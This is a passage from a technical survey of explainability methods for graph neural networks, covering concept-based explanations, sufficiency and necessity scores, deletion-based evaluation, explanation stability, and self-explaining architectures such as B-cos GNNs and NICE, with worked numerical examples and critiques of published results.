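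Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because GCExplainer's original tests on Mutagenicity and REDDIT-BINARY used max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each position of the representation. Max pooling preserves a strong signal from a single node but discards how many nodes produced it and where they were. When Magister and colleagues clustered the REDDIT-BINARY GNN's representations directly, completeness was above 0.92 at every message-passing layer and at most 0.5 at every pooling layer. These scores contradict their statement that the pooling layers seem to give more complete concepts. The low scores include 0.429 and 0.375, which match 3/7 and 3/8, so they may come from only a few graphs.

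The Subgraph Concept Network, published in April 2026, is a new kind of GNN with concepts at three levels:

1. Node concepts. After a few message-passing layers, it rescales each node's representation into a concept code.
2. Subgraph concepts. It divides each node among $K$ clusters, so that a node may belong 90% to one and 10% to another. For each cluster, it processes the whole graph again with separate layers, giving more weight to that cluster's nodes. It then averages the results, using the same weights, and turns the average into a concept code.
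3. Graph concepts. A small network gives each of the $K$ subgraphs an importance score between 0 and 1. The scores together form the graph's concept, and a simple final layer uses it to predict the label.

Four extra terms in the training loss encourage the network to assign nodes firmly to clusters, keep neighbouring nodes together, use every cluster, and treat similar nodes alike across graphs.

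On Grid-House, the network labelled 89.5% of the graphs correctly, compared with 80.4% for a similar network with mean pooling. But its subgraph concepts were weak predictors on their own. Magister and colleagues trained decision trees on one subgraph's concept at a time, on all of a graph's subgraph concepts, and on those concepts plus the importance scores. The table gives the trees' accuracy in percent.

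| Dataset | One subgraph concept | All subgraph concepts | With importance scores | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 55.9 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| Grid-House | 52.0 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 56.6 | 56.6 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 56.8 | 59.4 | 88.6 | 91.2 |

All four datasets have two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time. Most of the improvement comes from the importance scores, as expected, because the network makes its own prediction from them. But a score is much harder to interpret than a drawing of a house. In one Grid-House example, the grid and the house ended up in the same subgraph, with a score of 0.76, while parts of the base graph scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Magister and colleagues also note that the method doesn't ensure that a high score means "important". A reader could find both motifs in this explanation, but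 not the rule that a graph may contain only one of them.

HELP and the Subgraph Concept Network change the model, so neither is post-hoc. Someone who wants to understand a GNN already in use with these methods would have to train a different one, and its concepts might not apply to the original.

### Exemplars and rules for large graphs

Most of these global methods were designed for small graphs such as molecules. Armgaan and colleagues argue that they break down on large graphs with many node features, where subgraphs rarely repeat. Their method, GnnXemplar, makes coverage an explicit goal. It selects a fixed number of representative nodes, or exemplars, and describes what the nodes similar to each exemplar have in common.

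For each node, GnnXemplar finds the $k$ nodes with the closest representations among those the GNN assigns to the same class. An exemplar $v$ covers the set $R(v)$ of all nodes that have $v$ among their $k$ closest. The aim is to choose a set of exemplars $A$ that covers as many of the training nodes $V$ as possible:

$$\Pi(A) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in A} R(v)\right|}{|V|}.$$

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so GnnXemplar repeatedly adds the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered. Suppose one candidate covers nodes 1 to 4, another covers 3 to 5, and a third covers 5 and 6. After choosing the first, it picks the third because that adds two nodes, while the second adds only one. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. On very large graphs, GnnXemplar estimates each candidate's coverage from a random sample. Armgaan and colleagues derive a bound under which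 about 3,000 sampled nodes are enough to bring the estimate within five percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, however large the graph is.

A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short Python function. The model receives summaries of nodes that the exemplar covers and nodes that it doesn't, revises the rule based on which nodes the rule got wrong, and then translates the code into plain English. A node matches a class if it satisfies the rule of at least one of the class's exemplars, so a class can have several patterns, unlike in XGNN or GNNInterpreter.

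Armgaan and colleagues tested the rules on eight datasets with up to 169,343 nodes. The rules agreed with the GNN's predictions on 78% to 93% of test nodes. For comparison, the researchers adapted three other global methods: GNNInterpreter, the neuron-based method of Xuanyuan and colleagues, and GLGExplainer, which combines concepts into logical formulas. Only 10 of the 24 combinations of method and dataset produced a score, and the highest was 56%. In the other cases, the method ran out of memory, found no formula, or produced graphs that the researchers could not apply as rules.

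The memory failures support Armgaan and colleagues' claim about large graphs, since they occurred only on the three datasets with the most edges. The low scores are weaker evidence, because all three methods also scored only 30% to 50% on BA-Shapes, which is small and has no node features. The way the methods were adapted may be partly responsible. Armgaan and colleagues treated each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph and turned GNNInterpreter's output into a rule that requires an exact match. They state that GNNInterpreter can't handle continuous features, but Wang and Shen designed it to do so, and the failure comes from the exact matching. The comparison left out GCExplainer, even though it was built for node classification and doesn't need to match subgraphs, so it is still unknown whether GnnXemplar covers more than plain clustering.

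The rules can also leave out the part of the computation that most needs explaining. The language model is given the labels that the GNN predicts for a node's neighbours and can use them in a rule. On BA-Shapes, one condition for "not in a house" was having at least six neighbours that are not in a house. This condition may match the GNN's output very well, but it doesn't explain how the GNN recognises a house.

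## Does a selected subgraph show what the model relied on?

GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough for the GNN to make the same prediction, but the GNN may have relied on other edges when it processed the whole graph. Such doubts began with image models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights in image networks with random ones, and some types of saliency map barely changed. Those maps looked sensible but couldn't have shown what the networks had learned.

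### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is sufficient if the selected part alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing that part changes the prediction. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, measure both over a set of $n$ graphs:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\Phi(S_i) = \Phi(G_i)], \qquad \text{Necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\Phi(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \Phi(G_i)].$$

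Here $\Phi(G_i)$ is the label that the GNN predicts for graph $G_i$, $S_i$ is the explanation, and $G_i \setminus S_i$ is the rest of the graph. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, score a single explanation $R$ by making random changes to the graph. Let $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ be the share of changes outside $R$ that alter the predicted label, and $\delta_R$ the share of changes inside $R$ that do. Then

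$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = e^{-\delta_{\text{rest}}}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-\delta_R}, \qquad \mathrm{Faith}(R) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Suf}(R)\,\mathrm{Nec}(R)}{\mathrm{Suf}(R) + \mathrm{Nec}(R)}.$$

The faithfulness score is zero whenever sufficiency or necessity is zero. Azzolin and colleagues write that necessity is 1 when every change to $R$ alters the label, but their formula gives at most $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63.

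Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group, and a particular molecule has two, A and B. The table gives scores for four explanations, based only on deleting either the whole explanation or everything outside it.

| Explanation | Label if only this remains | Label if this is removed | Suf | Nec | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Mutagenic | Mutagenic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
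| Groups A and B | Mutagenic | Not mutagenic | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| A carbon ring | Not mutagenic | Mutagenic | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole molecule | Mutagenic | Not mutagenic | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Group A is sufficient for the label but not necessary, because group B triggers the label on its own. Group A's faithfulness score is therefore zero, the same as that of a carbon ring the GNN ignores. The whole molecule scores as high as the two nitro groups together, so the score is only useful with a limit on the subgraph's size.

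The result also depends on which changes one makes. If each change deletes A, B or both with equal probability, only one change in three alters the label. The necessity of the two groups together then falls from 0.63 to 0.28, even though the explanation is exactly right.

### Why the smallest explanation can score zero

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest subgraph that keeps the label can have zero necessity and zero faithfulness, even when the classifier's rule is very simple. Suppose a classifier labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. For a graph with several edges, the smallest subgraph with the same label is a single edge. Removing that edge leaves the others, so the label stays positive and both scores are zero.

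Their general result is that an explanation has a necessity above zero only if it overlaps with every minimal subgraph that guarantees the label. A subgraph guarantees the label if the label stays the same whatever other parts of the original graph one adds back. In the molecule, A and B each guarantee the label, so an explanation has to include at least part of both for its necessity to be above zero.

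For rules that depend on the presence of a motif, as in datasets with planted houses and rings, the smallest subgraph with the right label always guarantees that label, whatever else from the graph is added. This can fail for rules about the whole graph. Suppose a graph is positive only if every node has a neighbour, and the graph is a triangle. One edge with its two nodes is positive on its own, but adding the third node without its edges makes the label negative, so it takes two edges to guarantee the label.

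Azzolin and colleagues also show that the smallest explanations can fail to distinguish this rule from the earlier one, "has at least one edge". In any graph where both rules give a positive label, each edge on its own is a smallest explanation for both. Even someone who collected these explanations from all such graphs couldn't tell which rule the classifier followed.

Whether a necessity of zero is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know what is enough for this prediction, group A is a correct answer. But a chemist who removed A and expected a harmless molecule would be wrong.

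Kosan and colleagues tested nine explainers, including some designed to find sufficient subgraphs and some designed to find necessary ones. GNNExplainer was among the best at finding sufficient subgraphs, though no method was best on every dataset. All the methods for finding sufficient subgraphs scored low on necessity, especially on datasets with large graphs, but Kosan and colleagues point out that these methods weren't designed to find necessary ones.

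Counterfactual explainers test what the model relied on by looking for the smallest change that alters its prediction. On Tree-Grid, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 91% of the nodes tested. It removed 1.4 edges on average, and 93% of the removed edges belonged to the planted grid. Predictions for whole graphs were harder to change. RCExplainer, from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, was the best counterfactual method on most graph classification datasets, but it changed only 9% of the predictions on molecules tested for activity against HIV.

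### The planted motif as a standard

Comparing explanations with a planted motif avoids these difficulties, but only if the GNN uses the motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways the comparison can go wrong. The data may contain several patterns that each reveal the label, and the GNN may have learned one other than the planted motif. A GNN that predicts poorly may not have learned the motif at all. And some datasets are so easy that randomly chosen edges match the expected explanation.

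*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShapeGGen, a generator designed to avoid these problems. Its standard dataset is a graph of 13,150 nodes with about 1,200 planted houses. A node's label depends on whether it has one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood, so the GNN has to count houses instead of just detecting one. The expected explanation consists of all the house nodes within reach of the GNN's three layers.

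This makes the expected explanation unique, but it doesn't guarantee that a GNN will learn it. For instance, a GNN could get most labels right from the number of neighbours alone. Running the GNN on altered graphs is a more direct test because it depends on the model's own output.

### The deletion problem

Measuring sufficiency or necessity requires running the GNN on a graph with parts missing. If the GNN was trained on complete molecules, its training data included no isolated nitro groups. When its prediction changes, the deleted atoms may have mattered, or the remaining fragment may just be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

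The fragments can be quite unnatural. Kosan and colleagues checked whether the altered molecules that RCExplainer produced for the Mutagenicity dataset were still connected. Based on the original data, they expected about 233 connected molecules but found 70.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a GNN represented the valid toxic fragments of a toxic molecule more like non-toxic molecules. They also tested the usual faithfulness score, which compares the probability of the correct label before and after deletion, on real explainers and three artificial ones. "Truth" selects the expected edges, "Random" selects edges at random, and "Inverse" selects everything except the expected edges. Inverse got the best faithfulness score by far on a dataset of handwritten digits. Random came first on BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a ring.

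Their alternative lets the GNN adapt to the deletions:

1. Rank the edges of every graph by the importance that the explainer gives them.
2. Delete the top fraction $t$ from all the training and test graphs.
3. Continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The score is $\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}$, so a higher score means that the deleted edges were more informative.

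They checked this on a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on whether a graph contains houses or grids. Without the extra training, accuracy fell even when they deleted only irrelevant edges. With the extra training, deleting irrelevant edges didn't reduce accuracy, but deleting 10% of the edges, starting with those in the houses and grids, reduced it sharply.

The extra training solves one problem, but it also means that the GNN being tested is no longer the one being explained. Suppose most mutagenic molecules contain both a nitro group and another structure that predicts mutagenicity, and the original GNN relied on the nitro group. After the nitro groups are deleted, the GNN could learn to use the other structure, and its accuracy would recover. The test would then rate the nitro groups as uninformative, even though the original GNN relied on them. GInX-Eval therefore measures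 whether the deleted edges carry information that the rest of the graph lacks.

The same objection applies to an experiment by Kosan and colleagues. They removed the explanations from all the graphs, trained a new GNN on what was left, and found that it was nearly as accurate as the original. They concluded that explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. But if the data contain several clues to each label, a perfect explainer would give the same result.

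*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original GNN, but deletes only a random portion of the relevant edges at a time and averages the effect over many deletions. The altered graphs stay closer to the training data, so a change in the prediction is easier to interpret. However, partial deletions can understate the importance of parts that can substitute for each other, as with groups A and B.

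### GNNExplainer against random choices

Even a well-designed score means little until one knows what a random explanation would get. Agarwal and colleagues included random explanations when they tested eight explainers. They kept the top 25% of each explainer's nodes, edges or features, and measured accuracy as the overlap with the expected explanation: the number of items in both divided by the number in either. They measured unfaithfulness as

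$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p')},$$

where $p$ contains the GNN's probabilities for the full input and $p'$ those for the explanation alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two are. With two classes, unfaithfulness is 0.31 if the probability of the original label falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and 0.83 if it falls to 0.1.

The table shows edge explanations for ShapeGGen, and explanations for a task where the GNN has to recognise molecules with a benzene ring.

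| Method | ShapeGGen accuracy | ShapeGGen unfaithfulness | Benzene accuracy | Benzene unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.419 | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.375 |
| SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 | 0.371 | 0.513 |

GNNExplainer was only slightly more accurate than random choice on both datasets, but it was clearly more faithful on ShapeGGen. When Agarwal and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges on ShapeGGen, its accuracy was 0.102, below the 0.148 for random nodes. On mutagenic molecules, it was worse than random on both measures, with an accuracy of 0.031 against 0.044 and an unfaithfulness of 0.618 against 0.590.

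The best method also differs between the two measures. SubgraphX found the most expected edges on both datasets, yet its explanations were no more faithful than random ones. On the benzene task, Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, had the lowest unfaithfulness, 0.182, but was less accurate than random choice. Perhaps the GNN doesn't rely on the ring as a whole, or perhaps deletion distorts the faithfulness scores, but the results aren't enough to tell which.

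For node features, every explainer had an unfaithfulness score between 0.015 and 0.017, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as highly faithful. Random features scored 0.016, so the GNN's predictions barely changed whichever features remained.

In another test, they compared graphs with planted triangles and graphs with planted houses. Average unfaithfulness was 0.7476 for the houses and about 60% lower for the triangles. They concluded that explainers fail when the true explanation is large. The figure for houses is hard to reconcile with their tables, where the eight explainers' average on the house dataset is 0.48 for one type of GNN and 0.58 for another.

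The fixed 25% limit may also explain part of the gap. ShapeGGen builds the graph from small pieces, each with one motif. A triangle makes up 3 of about 12 nodes in its piece, or about 25%, while a house makes up 5 of about 11, or about 45%. With this limit, even a perfect explainer would have to leave out part of the houses.

GInX-Eval reports a similar result for GNNExplainer. Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers on six datasets and found that deleting random edges removed more information than deleting the edges chosen by several of the explainers, including PGExplainer and Integrated Gradients. Deleting GNNExplainer's edges had about the same effect as deleting random edges or the edges in the known explanation. Matching the known explanation is weak evidence in GNNExplainer's favor, because random deletion did about as much damage on every dataset with a known explanation except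 the benzene one. Amara and colleagues suggest that losing just a few of the expected edges is enough to spoil a pattern. If so, the test can identify poor explainers but can hardly distinguish a good one from random selection.

### Stability across seeds, noise and attacks

To measure how much explanations vary between runs, Kosan and colleagues ran explainers from three random starting points, or seeds. They kept the top ten edges from each run and calculated the overlap with the same formula as Agarwal and colleagues. An overlap of 0.18 means the runs share about three of their ten edges, and 0.80 means they share about nine.

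They also compared explanations of GNNs that had different architectures but were trained on the same data. The last column below is a rough estimate of the overlap between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, different seeds | GNNExplainer, different GNNs | RCExplainer, different seeds | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.05 |
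| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.07 |
| NCI1 (cancer screening) | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.18 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.19 |
| MUTAG | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.34 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.45 |

GNNExplainer was the least stable of the five methods in this test on every dataset except MUTAG, though its stability was always well above chance. More troubling, its explanations of two different GNNs overlapped almost as much as two explanations of the same GNN. If someone used GNNExplainer to compare two GNNs, random variation between runs could easily hide a difference in how they work.

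Sufficiency hardly varied between runs, and Kosan and colleagues infer that a prediction often has several equally good explanations. In the molecule with two nitro groups, for example, one run could select A and the next B, and both would be right. Users could run GNNExplainer several times and compare the results, but a single run does not show whether alternatives exist.

Explanations can also be unstable when the graph changes slightly. Kosan and colleagues added a few random edges to each graph and explained the predictions again. Explanations from methods that train one explainer for many graphs, such as PGExplainer and RCExplainer, changed less than those from GNNExplainer, which starts over for each graph. All the methods became less stable as the noise increased, and the new explanations overlapped even less with the originals when an attack chose which edges to add or remove.

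An attacker can also target the explanation. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), Li, Pang and colleagues showed that small changes to a graph can leave the GNN's prediction correct while the explainer returns a drastically different subgraph. People who use explanations to check a model could be misled without suspecting it, because the prediction would still be correct.

However, a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A method that always marked the same ten edges, whatever the GNN did, would be perfectly stable.

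### Networks that select their own subgraph

Some GNNs select a subgraph as part of making the prediction. One component, the extractor, gives each edge a weight and picks a subgraph. A second component, the classifier, predicts the label from that subgraph:

$$g(G) = f(q(G)),$$

where $q$ is the extractor and $f$ the classifier. If the extractor removes the other edges completely, the explanation is sufficient by design, because the classifier has nothing else to work with.

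The selected subgraph may not be necessary for the prediction. One such network penalises the average edge weight and the entropy of the weights, much as GNNExplainer does. Another, GSAT, penalises weights that carry more information than a preset level. Azzolin and colleagues prove that both kinds of training favour the smallest subgraph with the right label, assuming perfect accuracy and weights that are either on or off. For the molecule with two nitro groups, the ideal network would therefore select only one of them.

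The explanation also covers only the second half of the computation. The extractor processes the whole graph, and nothing explains why it picks a particular subgraph. In an extreme case, it could work out the label and signal it to the classifier by passing on one of two meaningless fragments. The classifier would then rely entirely on the fragment, but a reader couldn't learn from it why the molecule got its label.

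The available comparisons don't show that these networks do better than GNNExplainer. In GInX-Eval, GSAT and GNNExplainer both performed about as well as random deletion. Azzolin and colleagues propose a different improvement, adding a simple rule-based predictor for properties that don't depend on the graph's structure, so that the subgraph only has to account for the motifs. On three synthetic and five real datasets, this combination predicted labels at least as well as ordinary self-explaining networks, and it could recover short rules.

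### B-cos GNNs: exact contributions

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, build a network whose output is an exact sum of contributions from the node features. They replace the usual layers with a transform that responds strongly only when the input points in the same direction as the learned weights. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the transform is

$$f(x) = |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\,(\hat{w} \cdot x).$$

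With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary weighted sum. A higher $B$ shrinks the output when the two directions differ.

For $x = (3, 4)$, $\hat{w} = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $B = 2$, the weighted sum is 1.4 and the cosine is 0.28, so the output is 0.392. The first feature contributes $0.28 \times (-0.6) \times 3 = -0.504$ and the second contributes $0.28 \times 0.8 \times 4 = 0.896$, which add up to exactly 0.392.

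The same works for a whole GNN if it combines messages by adding them. For any one graph, all the layers together are equivalent to one matrix of weights multiplied by the node features. Adding up the contributions of a node's features gives that node's importance, without a mask, a search or any deletion.

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that an exact decomposition isn't enough on its own. Networks with ordinary ReLU layers allow a similar decomposition, but their weights for a given input don't generally align with patterns the network has learned to recognise. The weights also depend on the input, so removing a node changes the weights for the remaining nodes, and the node's contribution doesn't predict how the output would change without it. All contributions are assigned to node features, so edges influence the result only through the weights.

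To test the explanations, Groß and colleagues built a dataset of molecules with a benzene ring carrying two halogen atoms. The nine classes combine three types of halogen with three possible positions on the ring. An accurate GNN has to use both the atoms and the structure, because it needs the atoms to identify the type and the structure to identify the position. It is therefore much more likely to use the eight atoms that count as the correct explanation.

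In the reported experiments, B-cos GNNs matched the expected explanations better than GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and GSAT, with small losses in predictive accuracy. Their explanations were also orders of magnitude faster to compute than GNNExplainer's. The comparison with GSAT is less certain, because the experiments didn't reproduce its published accuracy on every dataset. Like HELP and the Subgraph Concept Network, B-cos GNNs are not post-hoc.

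### NICE: noise in place of deletion

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the deletion problem in existing GNNs to the mask itself. Even when the mask kept exactly the expected explanation, the GNN's representations moved away from those of the original graph, so a poor choice of edges couldn't be the only cause.

A mask multiplies each message by a weight between 0 and 1, so it makes messages smaller as well as removing information. If every edge has a weight of 0.5, the average squared size of the messages in the first layer falls to a quarter. If a mask keeps 7 of 40 equally strong edges and deletes the rest, the average falls to 17.5%. Further layers add to the effect. A prediction may then change because the values inside the GNN are unusually small, even if the mask has kept all the relevant edges.

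NICE replaces part of each message with noise of the same size. For a message $m$ and a weight $\rho$, the altered message is

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\; \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ but points in a random direction. With $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and with $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. The noise is as likely to point towards $m$ as away from it, so the average squared length stays the same for every $\rho$.

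Suppose the message is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the weight is 0.5. A mask turns the message into $(1.5, 2)$, which has length 2.5. If the noise is $(-4, 3)$, NICE turns the message into about $(-0.71, 4.95)$, which still has length 5 but points in a different direction.

The method then looks for a small set of edges whose messages it must restore to recover the original prediction. Because the noise is random, it repeats the test with different noise and penalises both the average loss of probability and the variation between repetitions. Finally, it restores the messages gradually and scores each edge by how much its message helps recover the prediction during this process.

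Luo and colleagues report that, averaged over eight datasets, NICE improved on the best competing method by 8.67% in recall (the share of expected edges found) and by 7.57% in AUC. GNNExplainer beat random choice on seven of the same eight datasets in a score that combines recall and precision. On the benzene task, it scored 25.9 and random choice scored 30.8.

These scores again assume that the GNN relies on the expected edges. NICE also only reduces the deletion problem, because training on real molecules doesn't expose a GNN to messages that point in random directions any more than to messages that are too small.

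## Do extracted concepts show what the model relied on?

A cluster of similar representations can show that the GNN encodes a pattern, but not that it uses the pattern, because later layers may not use everything a representation contains. For example, the image network that sorted bars by direction still encoded their colour, and a concept test wrongly rated colour as significant.

The six-node toy case shows how this can happen in a GNN. Suppose the final layer computes a score for "house" by subtracting the second number in a node's representation from 2.5, and the GNN predicts "house" if the score is positive. Nodes 1 and 2 score 1.5, nodes 3 and 4 score −1.5, and nodes 5 and 6 score −4.5, so the GNN labels all six correctly. Although nodes 3 and 4 have the same score, k-means puts node 3 with the houses and node 4 in the other cluster. The clusters differ most in the first number, which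 the final layer doesn't use.

One way to find out what a model uses is to change a representation and observe the output. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gradually moved a representation in the language model Llama 3.1 8B from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday". The probabilities of the model's output words changed smoothly.

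GCExplainer could be tested in a similar way by moving a node's representation from one cluster centre to another, but its evaluation did not include this. The result would also need careful interpretation, because such a move can change several numbers at once. In the toy case, moving from the centre of A to the centre of B raises both numbers. The score falls from 0.5 to −3.5 and the label changes, but only because the second number rises.

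### What completeness can establish

Magister and colleagues found that the completeness score was close to the GNN's accuracy on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and concluded that the concepts represent the GNN's reasoning well. But the decision tree used to compute that score is trained on the dataset's labels, not the GNN's predictions, so it could be as accurate as the GNN while making mistakes on different nodes.

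The two accuracies do limit how often the tree and the GNN can disagree. Let $c$ be the completeness, $a$ the GNN's accuracy, and $D$ the share of nodes for which they predict different labels, all measured on the same test nodes. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from nodes where they disagree. They can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Therefore

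$$|c - a| \;\le\; D \;\le\; (1 - c) + (1 - a).$$

The table applies this to GCExplainer's results. BA-Community and BA-Grid have two rows each because the paper's main text and appendix give their GNN accuracies in opposite order.

| Dataset | Completeness | GNN accuracy | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.6% | 9.6% |
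| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| BA-Grid, main text | 1.000 | 0.952 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| BA-Grid, appendix | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| BA-Community, main text | 0.678 | 0.990 | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| BA-Community, appendix | 0.678 | 0.952 | 27.4% | 37.0% |

The appendix is probably right, because nearly all the completeness scores for BA-Grid are multiples of 1/205, which suggests a test set of 205 nodes. An accuracy of 0.990 would then mean 203 correct nodes. No whole number of nodes gives 0.952. Either way, the tree's predictions differ from the GNN's on more than a quarter of the nodes in BA-Community.

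BA-Grid's perfect completeness score is a problem for a different reason. The tree correctly labels every node that the GNN gets wrong, so the label predicted from a node's concept can't explain any of the GNN's mistakes.

On the other three datasets, the tree and the GNN must agree on at least 90% of the nodes, but that isn't strong evidence for GCExplainer, because any two classifiers that are each 95% accurate agree at least that often, however differently they work. Training the tree on the GNN's predictions would measure agreement directly, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the GNN uses. If each node in the toy case had its own cluster, a tree could reproduce every prediction without showing that the GNN ignores the first number.

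The bound doesn't apply to GCExplainer's results for graph classification, where completeness is averaged over nodes and the GNN's accuracy is averaged over graphs. Suppose there are five mutagenic molecules, each with three nitro atoms and 17 others, and five non-mutagenic molecules, each with 20 other atoms. The two concepts are "nitro" and "other". Most "other" atoms belong to non-mutagenic molecules, so the tree labels them all non-mutagenic and is right for 115 of the 200 atoms, or 57.5%. But the GNN could score 100% by labeling a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro atom.

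Magister and Liò (2026) acknowledge in *Concept Graph Convolutions* that one node's concept can't represent a whole graph well. They instead train the tree on how often each concept occurs in the graph, much as HELP does. The bound then applies, as long as the tree and the GNN are scored on the same graphs.

Their results also show that completeness can be high when the model's predictions are poor. On REDDIT-BINARY, an attention network labelled 48.1% of the graphs correctly, about the same as guessing, but a decision tree using concepts extracted from the network reached 69.0%. On STARS, where the task is to count the star-shaped motifs in a graph, the network scored 33.3% and the tree 54.7%.

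Graph size may explain the STARS result. Magister and Liò gave every node in STARS the same features, and an attention network averages over neighbours, so all the nodes may have ended up with the same concept. The count of that concept would still equal the number of nodes in the graph, and graphs with more stars tend to be larger. The tree would then be using information that the network's predictions didn't reflect.

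### Why concept methods can look more faithful than they are

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that common tests make unsupervised concept methods for image models look more faithful than they are. The methods they study give each class a few concept directions and an importance for each concept. Measuring faithfulness requires a surrogate, a simpler function meant to reproduce the model's output from the explanation.

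Some surrogates do too much of the computation themselves. The test for ICE, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, rebuilds the full representation from the concepts and then applies the network's own final layer. The test for ConceptSHAP, another concept method, trains a two-layer network to do the rebuilding. A user who sees a handful of concepts can't do either calculation, so the test results partly reflect steps that the explanation doesn't contain. Both tests also ignore the importances shown to the user and check only one class per image.

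Other tests delete a concept and measure how much the network's performance falls. ACE covers the concept's pixels with grey, while CRAFT, which also uses matrix factorisation, sets the concept's value to zero. But these deletions may leave part of the concept in place or affect other concepts. The altered image or representation may also be out-of-distribution, as in deletion tests for GNNs. Both problems weaken the evidence from ACE's deletion test.

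### SURF's linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. It predicts the output for class $i$ by adding up the concept values, each multiplied by its importance:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(h).$$

Here $p_{i,k}(h)$ is the value of the class's $k$-th concept in the representation $h$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance. SURF requires no training and uses everything the user sees.

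The formula has the same form as the network's final layer. Apart from a constant, that layer computes $y_i = h \cdot f_i$, where $f_i$ contains the learned weights for class $i$. This can be written as

$$y_i = \lVert f_i \rVert \left( h \cdot \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert} \right),$$

which is one concept direction multiplied by one importance. For $h = (2, 1)$ and $f_i = (3, 4)$, the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the concept's value is 2 and its importance is 5. The output is 10, the same as $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1$.

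SURF measures errors in two ways. One is the average difference between the network's and the surrogate's logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The other compares the probabilities over $C$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|.$$

This second error is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The first class is the most likely in both, but the error is 0.15. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because logits have no fixed scale, while errors on unlikely classes may barely change the probabilities.

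To check the measure, they started with a perfect explanation made from the final layer's own weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concept directions too. A good measure should show no error at first and more error as the explanation becomes more random. Each cell below gives the share of images for which the surrogate predicted the same class as the network, followed by the probability error.

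| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE's test | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

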